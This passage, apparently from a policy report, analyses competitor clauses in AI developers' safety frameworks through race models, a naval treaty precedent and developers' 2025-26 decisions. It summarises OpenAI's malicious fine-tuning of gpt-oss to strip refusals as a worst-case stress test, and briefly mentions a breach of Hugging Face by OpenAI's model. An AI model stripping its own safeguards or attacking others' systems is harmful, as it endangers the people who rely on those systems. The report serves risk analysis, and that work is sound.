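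Adding teams raises the danger because each team is then less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lower safety, while a small cut improves its chances by as much as before. Information also matters. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
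|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

With two teams, a race that would otherwise be perfectly safe has a 42% chance of disaster when each team knows the other's capabilities. When all teams have this information, the strongest can see how close its nearest rival is, and it cuts its safety to stay ahead if the gap is small. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take the risks, and they are less likely to win.

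Both results have exceptions. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but full information can be safer than private information when enmity (e) and μ are both low. For two teams with μ and e both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with full information and 78% with private information. Extra teams can also make a race with private information slightly safer if capability matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that took few risks. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

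Armstrong and colleagues also describe a "ratchet effect", in which teams take turns lowering their precautions slightly until they reach the equilibrium. This resembles the fall from 80 to 1, but no team in the model has promised to remain more protective than a rival, so every team is free to behave like developer C. If every developer in a group had made OpenAI's promise and judged the others correctly, they would stop lowering their safeguards at the level of the least protective developer.

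The percentages follow from made-up values of μ and e, so they aren't forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release AI models every few months and can respond to each other. It counts only the winner's safety, so it leaves out the harm that a trailing developer can do, for example by publishing the weights of an AI model that helps novices make pathogens.

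### What later models and an experiment add

Later work supports the finding that more competitors usually mean more danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that fragmenting the industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

The finding on information looks less secure once companies can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop at any speed, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

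The firms race when risk is low. When risk is high, they can sustain a safe pace, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Both outcomes are possible at intermediate risk. In one example from that range, two evenly matched firms each get 0.40 per unit of initial profit if they keep to the safe pace and about 0.345 if they race. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. This is close to an assurance game, in which both firms prefer mutual restraint but neither can bring it about alone.

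In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. If a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only after they are deployed, the firm can build a lead before the rival responds. At moderate risk, firms can keep to a safe pace only if they see each other's new capabilities soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for what they see, which is more like the situation of developers that keep releasing models and revising their safeguards.

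*Racing to Ruin* complicates the case for transparency. In its model, firms can stop developing but can't start again, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the danger is high relative to the profit from continuing, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. In an example with an extremely high danger, an average of one disaster per year of racing if a unit of time is a year, endless racing is an equilibrium if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. This limit is shorter when the race is less dangerous. At 0.55 disasters per year, the same formula gives 6 years.

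Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm fear that its rival might never stop. In one version of the high-danger example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational enough to stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than 2.3 years on average to reach its rival, both may still stop at the same time. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each is tempted to keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and let the other follow. Partial transparency can therefore be worse than either very little or a lot. A company that may relax its safeguards unless it has evidence of its rivals' restraint has a similar reason to wait for them to show restraint first.

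These models disagree with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which no shared catastrophe, however large, deters the players from racing. That result makes most sense if each player expects a rival to cause the same catastrophe anyway, so that by holding back it would only lose the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sometimes reduce the danger by slowing down, which gives them a reason to do so. Who bears the loss also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves. This gives a reckless developer a self-interested reason for caution, which is weaker when the catastrophe would hit its careful rivals just as hard.

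In the laboratory experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants tended to reciprocate rather than race regardless of their opponent, basing their choices between safe and unsafe development partly on what the opponent had just done. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. This supports the idea that one company's carelessness can spread, and it suggests that developers trying to catch up are the most likely to start a decline in safeguards. But participants in an idealized game don't have employees, regulators or reputations, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of these pressures than of their strength at real companies.

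### The naval escalator clause of 1936

Governments tried a competitor clause for battleships in the 1930s. The United States, France, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936. It limited the size of warships and their guns, capping battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. Japan had withdrawn from the conference and wasn't bound by the treaty.

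The gun limit was the first to be relaxed. Under Article 4, it would rise from 14 to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington treaty of 1922 failed to agree to the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, according to diplomatic papers listed by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, and the higher limit took effect.

The limit on size had a separate escalator clause, Article 25. If a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship that broke certain limits, each party could depart from those limits as far as it considered necessary for its national security. It first had to notify the others of the exact departure it planned and its reasons. The parties then had to consult each other and try to minimize the departures. After three months, they could go ahead with the departures, subject to any agreement they had reached.

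Early in 1938, Britain, France and the United States heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether this was true, according to Time. Japan refused to give details. *Details Refused*, a newspaper report from that February, summarizes Japan's reply. Japan objected that the three powers were treating it as a violator of treaties it hadn't signed, and offered instead to discuss limits on the overall size of navies.

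The United States wanted to use the clause anyway, with no new upper limit. In a telegram to its embassy in London that March, the U.S. State Department (1938) admitted that Article 25 was "open to serious objection" because the evidence wasn't completely convincing. But the suspicion was correct, since Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November.

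On 30 June 1938, Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard (1938), the official record of parliamentary debates, the minister in charge of the British navy said this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three countries could agree on. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for now and hoped other European powers would do the same.

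The higher limit spread beyond the countries that had responded to Japan. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on the same day, and Italy joined the new limit in December, according to the British government's record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Japanese naval circles had already warned in April that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the escalation led to construction, according to another newspaper report, *Navy Strength*. That threat was partly a pretext, since Japan was already building the *Yamato*, but it shows how easily each side could present its own escalation as a response to the other's.

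The episode matches the fall in the table in several ways. A country that had made no promise triggered the change, its secrecy made proof difficult, and countries that had kept to the old limit ended up with a looser one. The right to depart from the old limits also lasted for the rest of the treaty's term, so those limits wouldn't automatically have returned if Japan had changed course.

The treaty nonetheless had restraints that OpenAI's clause lacks. The parties had to give notice, explain their reasons, consult and normally wait three months. They ended up with a common ceiling measured in tons. OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement but no notice or consultation, and its minimum level of safeguards depends on its rival's.

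The naval comparison is weakest in explaining why a developer would relax its safeguards. A navy facing larger battleships could argue that it needed larger ones to defend itself, but a developer that weakens its own refusals doesn't become safer from a rival's badly protected biology model. It mainly recovers customers or time. A developer might claim that it needs a more capable model to defend against a rival's, but that would be a reason to build the model, not to weaken its safeguards.

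## What early detection is worth when the response depends on rivals

When testers find a dangerous capability early, the developer gains time to build safeguards. That time is worth much less if the developer can abandon the work once a rival catches up. Four quantities determine how much harm testing averts:

- p, the chance that the model is dangerous;
- d, the chance that the tests find the danger if it is there;
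- r, the chance that the developer responds with full safeguards and keeps working until they are complete;
- H, the harm that the completed safeguards prevent.

The expected harm averted is p × d × r × H. Suppose p is 0.3, d is 0.8 and H is 100 units of harm. A developer that always finishes its safeguards (r = 1) averts 24 units on average, while one that finishes them 8% of the time (r = 0.08) averts about 2. Better tests can't make up the difference. Raising d from 0.8 to 0.95 averts another 4.5 units if the developer always finishes, but less than 0.4 if it finishes 8% of the time.

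A clause like OpenAI's affects only r. OpenAI still has to test its model and classify it as High, so p and d stay the same, but it may apply less than full safeguards once a rival has a comparable model without them. If a company's threshold rises with rivals' models, as Amazon's may, the response can fail earlier, because the company may detect the capability but no longer classify it as dangerous.

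A careless rival can also lower H if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so the clause tends to reduce r when H has already fallen. But when risks add up across developers, a rival's carelessness barely changes H.

### The chance of finishing the safeguards

Suppose a developer needs S weeks to build full safeguards, and its tests give L weeks of warning before the model is ready for release. When the model is ready, S − L weeks of work remain, and the developer holds the model back in the meantime. A rival may match the model during those weeks. The median wait for this is m weeks from the day the developer's model is ready. The rival lacks comparable safeguards with probability q, and the developer then relaxes its own with probability u. The chance that the developer completes its full safeguards is

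r = 1 − q·u·(1 − 2^(−(S−L)/m)), for S at least L.

The formula is this report's own illustration, not a published result. It assumes that a rival that hasn't caught up has the same chance of doing so each week, so the chance that the developer is still alone halves every m weeks.

With S = 26, m = 7 and no advance warning, the rival has a 92% chance of catching up before the safeguards are complete. If q and u are both 0.5, the developer relaxes in a quarter of those cases, so r is about 0.77. Thirteen weeks of warning raise it to 0.82. If rivals are always careless and the developer always relaxes (q and u are both 1), r is about 0.08 without advance warning and 0.28 with 13 weeks. If the developer never relaxes, u is 0 and r is 1, because the formula leaves out every other reason to release a model early.

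Each extra week of warning is worth more than the last. With q and u at 1, the first 13 weeks raise r by 20 percentage points and the next 13 raise it by 72. The gains grow because a rival has plenty of time to catch up during the long delay that follows a modest warning, but very little when the warning covers almost the whole job.

A firmer commitment can raise r more than an earlier warning can. If q stays at 0.5 and the developer cuts u from 0.5 to 0.25, r rises from 0.77 to 0.88. The developer would need almost 20 weeks of warning to reach 0.88 without changing u.

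### What the formula leaves out

Nobody has published estimates of q or u for any developer, so 0.5 is a placeholder. Both may also depend on the other quantities. For example, a company that expects to wait six months has more reason to look for grounds to relax its safeguards than one that expects to wait a week.

Rivals may also be more predictable than the formula assumes. If a careless rival always caught up after exactly seven weeks, and the developer always relaxed its safeguards in response, 13 weeks of warning would achieve nothing, because 13 weeks of work would remain. With 19 weeks of warning, only seven weeks of work would remain, and the developer would finish just in time. A company that knows its rival's schedule could work out whether a given warning is long enough.

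The formula also assumes only one rival. If a careful rival catches up first, a careless one may follow before the safeguards are complete. Suppose rivals keep catching up at the same average rate, half of them are careless, and the developer decides once, with u at 0.5, whether to relax when a careless one appears. Without advance warning, r is then about 0.64 instead of 0.77.

Slow confirmation has the opposite effect, because OpenAI can keep building safeguards while it confirms a rival's failings. A six-week confirmation is equivalent to six more weeks of warning. With 13 weeks of warning and q and u at 1, it raises r from 0.28 to 0.50.

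The formula covers only the period before the safeguards are complete, but a competitor clause still applies afterward. If a rival caught up a month later, the developer could relax the safeguards it had finished, so r overstates lasting protection. It also counts half-finished safeguards as worthless, which understates their value.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The seven-week figure in the example comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

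This differs slightly from the wait that m represents, because a developer can overtake itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the top position after 61 days to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro. A competitor clause depends on when another company catches up. The table shows how long that took, based on Epoch's scores and release dates, for models that led the index from August 2025.

| Leading model | Release | First model from another company with at least its score | Weeks until then |
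|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 15 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 12 |

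The median lead is nine weeks. No rival had matched the next leader, April's GPT-5.5 Pro, by the end of June, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points after less than seven weeks, a difference well within the uncertainty of the scores. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

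Open-weight models take longer to catch up, but anyone can remove their safeguards, so q is close to 1. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tests to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers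 the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025, open-weight models had mostly trailed by 6 to 10 months.

It is unclear whether the gap in cyber capabilities is still shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on its cyber index. The two organizations use different tests, so the figures don't show that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

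The table shows the formula's results for several values of m, with S still at 26 weeks. Seventeen weeks is about four months, and 30 weeks is about seven.

| m, in weeks | q = u = 0.5, no warning | q = u = 0.5, 13 weeks' warning | q = u = 1, no warning | q = u = 1, 13 weeks' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 17 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
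| 30 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The bottom rows fit an open-weight rival better than the top rows do, except that q should be 1. For an open-weight rival that is 30 weeks behind and certain to be careless (m = 30, q = 1, u = 0.5), r is about 0.77 without warning, the same as for a closed rival that is seven weeks behind and equally likely to be careful or careless. Thirteen weeks of warning raise r to 0.87 for the open-weight rival but only to 0.82 for the closed one, so early detection is worth more when the careless rivals are far behind.

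### Why benchmark lags are a rough guide to thresholds

None of these measurements shows when a rival crosses a capability threshold. Epoch's general index averages over many abilities, most of them harmless, while a threshold might concern helping someone make a known pathogen. A company could match a competitor's overall score while lagging well behind in biology, or the reverse. The general lag is four months, but the lag on Epoch's cyber index is six to seven, so the estimate can depend on which ability is measured. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

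Past lags may also be a poor guide to how quickly open-weight models will match a large jump. AISI's comparison covers closed models up to February 2026. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

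A lag also measures how old a level of capability is, rather than how long the current leader will stay ahead. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on another index. But Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show when an open-weight model will match it. Individual lags can also differ widely from the average. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

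In the formula, m also runs from the day a model is ready, while the indexes compare release dates. If a developer held back a finished model for six months to build safeguards, its measured lead would be six months shorter. Rivals would also have no access to the model during those months, so they couldn't copy its methods from its answers or train their own models on those answers. That could make m longer for a withheld model than for a released one.

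On the other hand, a rival's unreleased model doesn't appear on an index either, although it could already trigger OpenAI's clause. Leaks and hiring could also help rivals catch up with a withheld model. Seven weeks is a reasonable starting point for a close commercial rival, but to estimate the value of its own warnings, a company would need tests of whether its rivals' models reach the threshold with safeguards switched off.

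### Whether publishing a detection calms a race

A developer that detects a dangerous capability also has to decide whom to tell. A public warning could make rivals more careful, which would lower q. It could also show rivals how far ahead the developer is and make them hurry, which would shorten m.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, analyze this trade-off for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. They extend the race model of Armstrong and colleagues so that the better performer is no longer certain to win. How much a lead matters depends on the race's "decisiveness". A state whose performance is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and more than 99% of the time at 10.

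When the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less and take fewer risks if they are far apart, but both cut safety drastically to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is safer overall than each state knowing only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's. This applies to AI because a trailing developer can still release a dangerous model.

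The first nuclear bomb illustrates the harm of not knowing a rival's progress. American scientists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but fear that Germany was ahead gave them a reason to put speed before safety. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Accurate news that Germany was far behind might have eased the pressure to race.

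Epoch's figures suggest that AI developers are often close to each other, which makes disclosure more dangerous. But the race hasn't been very decisive so far. The lead has repeatedly changed hands, and companies that lose it keep selling models and sometimes regain it. Under the race model, disclosure is the better choice when decisiveness is low. That could change for an AI system that automates AI research, because the first company to have it might turn a small lead into a lasting one. A public announcement that a company has reached that threshold could therefore be riskier than an announcement that it has reached a biology threshold.

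Developers may also have selfish reasons to publish. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons from earlier research on patent races, including showing strength and getting risk-averse competitors to drop out. Rivals and governments may discount an announcement that a model is dangerously capable, because it also advertises the model. If only the cautious competitors drop out, those that remain will be less cautious on average, which raises q.

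A trailing company can also learn from an announcement that it is further behind than it thought, which could encourage the kind of unsafe choices that participants made in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of states that may deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, gives a more hopeful result. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one isn't very capable, the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In that case, the leader's warning still gives others time to prepare before the rival catches up.

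A developer's rivals may need to know how it responds to the danger more than they need to know about the danger itself. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* already know how quickly the risk rises with the technology, but each needs to know whether the other has stopped. If stopping is immediately visible and each firm knows the other is rational, every equilibrium ends development by the point at which a firm would rather stop than continue, even if it optimistically assumes that its rival will advance no further. If the news arrives after a fairly short delay, the firms overshoot this point by an average amount that shrinks at least in proportion to the delay.

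This gives a real developer a reason to publish what it is doing along with what it found. If rivals learn only that its model crossed the threshold, they learn that they need to catch up. Adding that it has stopped the model's release until named safeguards are ready also gives them some reason to hold back, at least if they would prefer a joint delay. Outsiders would need some way to check the claim.

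Publication's effect on q could easily outweigh its effect on m. With 13 weeks of warning and q and u at 1, r is 0.28. If publication made rivals hurry, so that m fell from seven weeks to five, r would fall to 0.16. If it also persuaded three in ten rivals to adopt comparable safeguards, r would rise to 0.42 despite the shorter wait. These changes are invented, but they show that a developer shouldn't judge publication only by whether it speeds rivals up.

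### Whether fixed triggers distort the tests

As defenders of flexible policies argue, a fixed trigger gives a company a reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed the threshold. Of the four quantities, the trigger raises r but may lower d.

In defending Anthropic's rewrite, Karnofsky argues that pausing or slowing down alone, as the old policy required at its higher thresholds, could be extremely damaging to the company and do the public little good. He writes that he felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

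His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, since he worked on the policy and had little to gain by admitting this about his employer. It is weaker evidence that fixed triggers lead to wrong findings, because he had been pushing for the change for about a year and had a reason to justify it.

Anthropic's earlier behavior suggests that a company's willingness to admit it has crossed a threshold depends more on whether it can manage the required response than on whether the threshold is fixed. In May 2025, the company activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. Karnofsky regards the jailbreak protections that the policy required as ambitious but achievable. He saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements for the higher thresholds in time without a pause or something close to one.

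The comparison between a fixed trigger and a flexible policy depends on d × r. Suppose a fixed trigger makes r equal to 1 but lowers d to 0.5, while a flexible policy keeps d at 0.8. The flexible policy then averts more harm only if its r is above 0.625. With S = 26, m = 7 and no advance warning, that requires q × u to be below about 0.41. The flexible policy's product is 0.62 when q and u are both 0.5, but falls to 0.06 when both are 1, compared with 0.50 for the fixed trigger.

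A competitor clause also creates a new temptation, because the company can find that a rival's safeguards are poor instead of having to find that its own model is harmless. It usually knows less about the rival. Disagreement over Anthropic's findings also continued after the company dropped its fixed limits. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the threshold for automated AI research concerned models from July 2026, five months after the rewrite. Anthropic still had something to lose from a positive finding, which could have led to a duty to delay.

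Outside testers could reduce the distortion without the company having to relax its response. If METR or a government institute decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, the company's reluctance to stop would affect d less. A fixed trigger would then keep its main advantage, although the company would still have an incentive to limit what the testers could see or to rewrite the threshold.

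### What survives when a developer relaxes

An early warning lets the developer build more of its safeguards, even if it never completes them. Suppose it works at a steady pace from the day of the warning until it finishes or relaxes its safeguards. With m at seven weeks and q and u at 1, it completes an average of 36% of the work without advance warning and 78% with 13 weeks' warning. Its chance of finishing rises only from 8% to 28%, so r understates the benefit of the extra weeks.

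The protection from a partly finished set of safeguards depends on which ones the developer builds first and whether it keeps them. Refusals and monitoring can each stop some attackers without the other planned safeguards. Security for model weights may be worth much less if it has one important gap, since a thief needs only one way in. A developer that might later relax its safeguards should therefore start with those that work independently, except where theft is the main danger.

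A warning also gives other people time to prepare, if the developer tells them. If rivals are always careless, the first unprotected model appears a median of seven weeks after the developer's own model is ready. Thirteen weeks of earlier warning extend the preparation time to 20 weeks, whether or not the developer later relaxes its safeguards. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

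Some defenders can do much more with 20 weeks than others. A software company can fix flaws that a model has found, but hospitals that use the software may take far longer to install the fixes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the objection that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. It also reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's model, so a capable open-weight model can help defenders as well as attackers.

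Defenders who prepare in public can help attackers. In tests that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Defenders who learn of a dangerous cyber capability therefore have to deliver fixes quickly, and until those fixes reach users, a private warning may be better than a public one.

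Governments are harder to warn than software companies, because the evidence is often ambiguous. Karnofsky describes a wide gap between when a company can no longer show that the risk is low and when it can convince others that the risk is high. More than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A government warned on ambiguous evidence may reasonably wait for more, and it could lose most of the 20 weeks. The warning would be more useful if the developer and the government had agreed in advance on what evidence would justify action.

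Faster safeguards have the same effect on r as earlier warnings, because S and L enter the formula only as the difference between them. With q and u at 1, either cutting S from 26 weeks to 13 or adding 13 weeks of warning raises r from 0.08 to 0.28. Doing both makes the safeguards ready on the same day as the model, and r is then 1 however close or careless the rivals are.

Developers also have less reason to relax safeguards that take fewer resources to run, which lowers u. If OpenAI's new monitoring took half as much computing power, for example, the company would have more capacity to compete without dropping it. Developers can also apply what they learn from building a safeguard to later models. A developer that has trained a classifier to recognize dangerous biology requests can adapt it for its next model in less time than it would take to build a new one, even if it relaxed the original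 safeguard after a rival caught up.

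## What developers did in 2025 and 2026 when rivals were close

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause by the start of December 2026. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment it makes because a rival lacks comparable safeguards, and no such announcement is known. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, doesn't mention the clause, though it would have been a natural place for an announcement because it discusses what OpenAI lost by its own pause.

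Anthropic had its own exception from October 2024 to February 2026. Using it would also have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk, which it doesn't appear to have done. Google DeepMind's silence is less informative because the company never promised to tell anyone if rivals' conduct affected its safeguards.

### A trigger that open-weight models have arguably met

OpenAI may have had grounds for an announcement even though it didn't make one. In February 2026, it treated a newly launched model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, which it did as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). By October, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored about as high on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best closed models had in March or April, after OpenAI's first High launch. Anyone can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards, so they are hardly comparable to OpenAI's.

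This argument isn't conclusive, because an index score doesn't show that a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI labelled GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, so even that model may have fallen short. But OpenAI can download GLM-5.3, strip out its refusals and run its own tests, so it could check whether the trigger had been met much more easily than with a closed rival.

There is less evidence in biology. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards there in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, again as a precaution. Open-weight models have since surpassed mid-2025 systems in general ability, but that is weak evidence of their ability in biology.

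OpenAI may have had no use for the clause. Its best models are well ahead of GLM-5.3, so weakening their safeguards could give attackers help that they can't get from an open-weight model, which would fail the clause's condition on overall risk. OpenAI can also count rivals' models in the baseline for an ordinary deployment decision, arguably without announcing anything.

An outsider would struggle to tell if a developer had relaxed safeguards because of rivals without saying so. CNA reported that on 5 November OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model it rates High, to every approved customer of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorized security work. Better safeguards could justify wider access, as could defenders' need for the model or the fact that attackers already had GLM-5.3. Nothing in the announcement points to rivals as the reason, but the decision would look much the same if they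 were.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI has publicly compared a model with rivals' models in at least one release decision. In August 2025, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because it couldn't withdraw the weights or stop people from retraining the models, it tried to find out before the release how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger one.

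*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the tests, which used a method called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

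Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High in both areas, and with rivals' open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3. It did slightly better than the rival open-weight models on some biology tests, but the researchers concluded that it didn't substantially advance what open-weight models could do.

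OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the model had not reached High, even after this training. According to Wallace and colleagues, the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 helped OpenAI classify gpt-oss, and rivals' releases couldn't affect that result. The comparison with rivals' models addressed marginal risk. Since gpt-oss was below High, OpenAI's framework didn't require High safeguards, so the company had no requirement to relax. If the model had reached High, the comparison with rivals would have been the main remaining argument for releasing it, and OpenAI would have had to decide whether the competitor clause applied.

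o3 was probably not far below the High threshold in biology, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. Attackers may also find better ways to train gpt-oss, and they can keep trying as long as the weights are in circulation. Retraining the model before release is still a much stronger test than checking whether the original version refuses dangerous requests.

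The release also raised the baseline for other developers. A developer that compares its next model with the best open-weight model can now use gpt-oss, with its slight gains in biology, for that comparison.

### Anthropic's hold on Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from most customers for about four months. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held the model back from February to June. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In April, Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview, called it too dangerous for the public and gave access only to a limited group.

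Anthropic's policy, as rewritten in February, didn't clearly require any of this. Its list of core threats didn't include cyberattacks, and its promises to delay covered only models that could transform AI research. The decision is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do than of how well the company's written commitments worked.

Rivals were close for at least part of the hold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also made a large advance in cyber capability, came out in April too. Anthropic could then have argued that its own release would add little because attackers would soon have similar help from elsewhere, but it kept the restrictions until June. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, though, so Anthropic wasn't responding to a careless rival that had released an equally dangerous model.

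The danger remained when the hold ended. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Presumably, the protection around the models had changed instead. Tech Trenches reports that in November Anthropic was taking the same approach with some newer models, holding them back from general release until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.

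Despite the restrictions on access, an unauthorized group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. Limiting a release to trusted customers keeps out most attackers only if the company also protects those customers' accounts and its own systems.

Amodei estimated the cost months later, while defending the company's record. But some cost is plausible, because a company that can't sell its best model to most customers loses revenue and gives rivals time to catch up.

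### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a similar decision under a more specific rule. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based the announcement on internal tests from the previous few days and on experts' assessments, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*.

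OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its stronger security requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), those requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organizations test the model before release.

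OpenAI went further on 18 August. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Astra work OpenAI had paused would not resume until the company had moved it to the more secure systems, and that the company had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. According to Axios, OpenAI had also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September.

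OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the rule took effect. If the rule took effect on 1 September, OpenAI could say that it had already specified the safeguards and had nothing left to halt. If it took effect on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability, OpenAI complied only in part, because work that met the new security requirements could continue.

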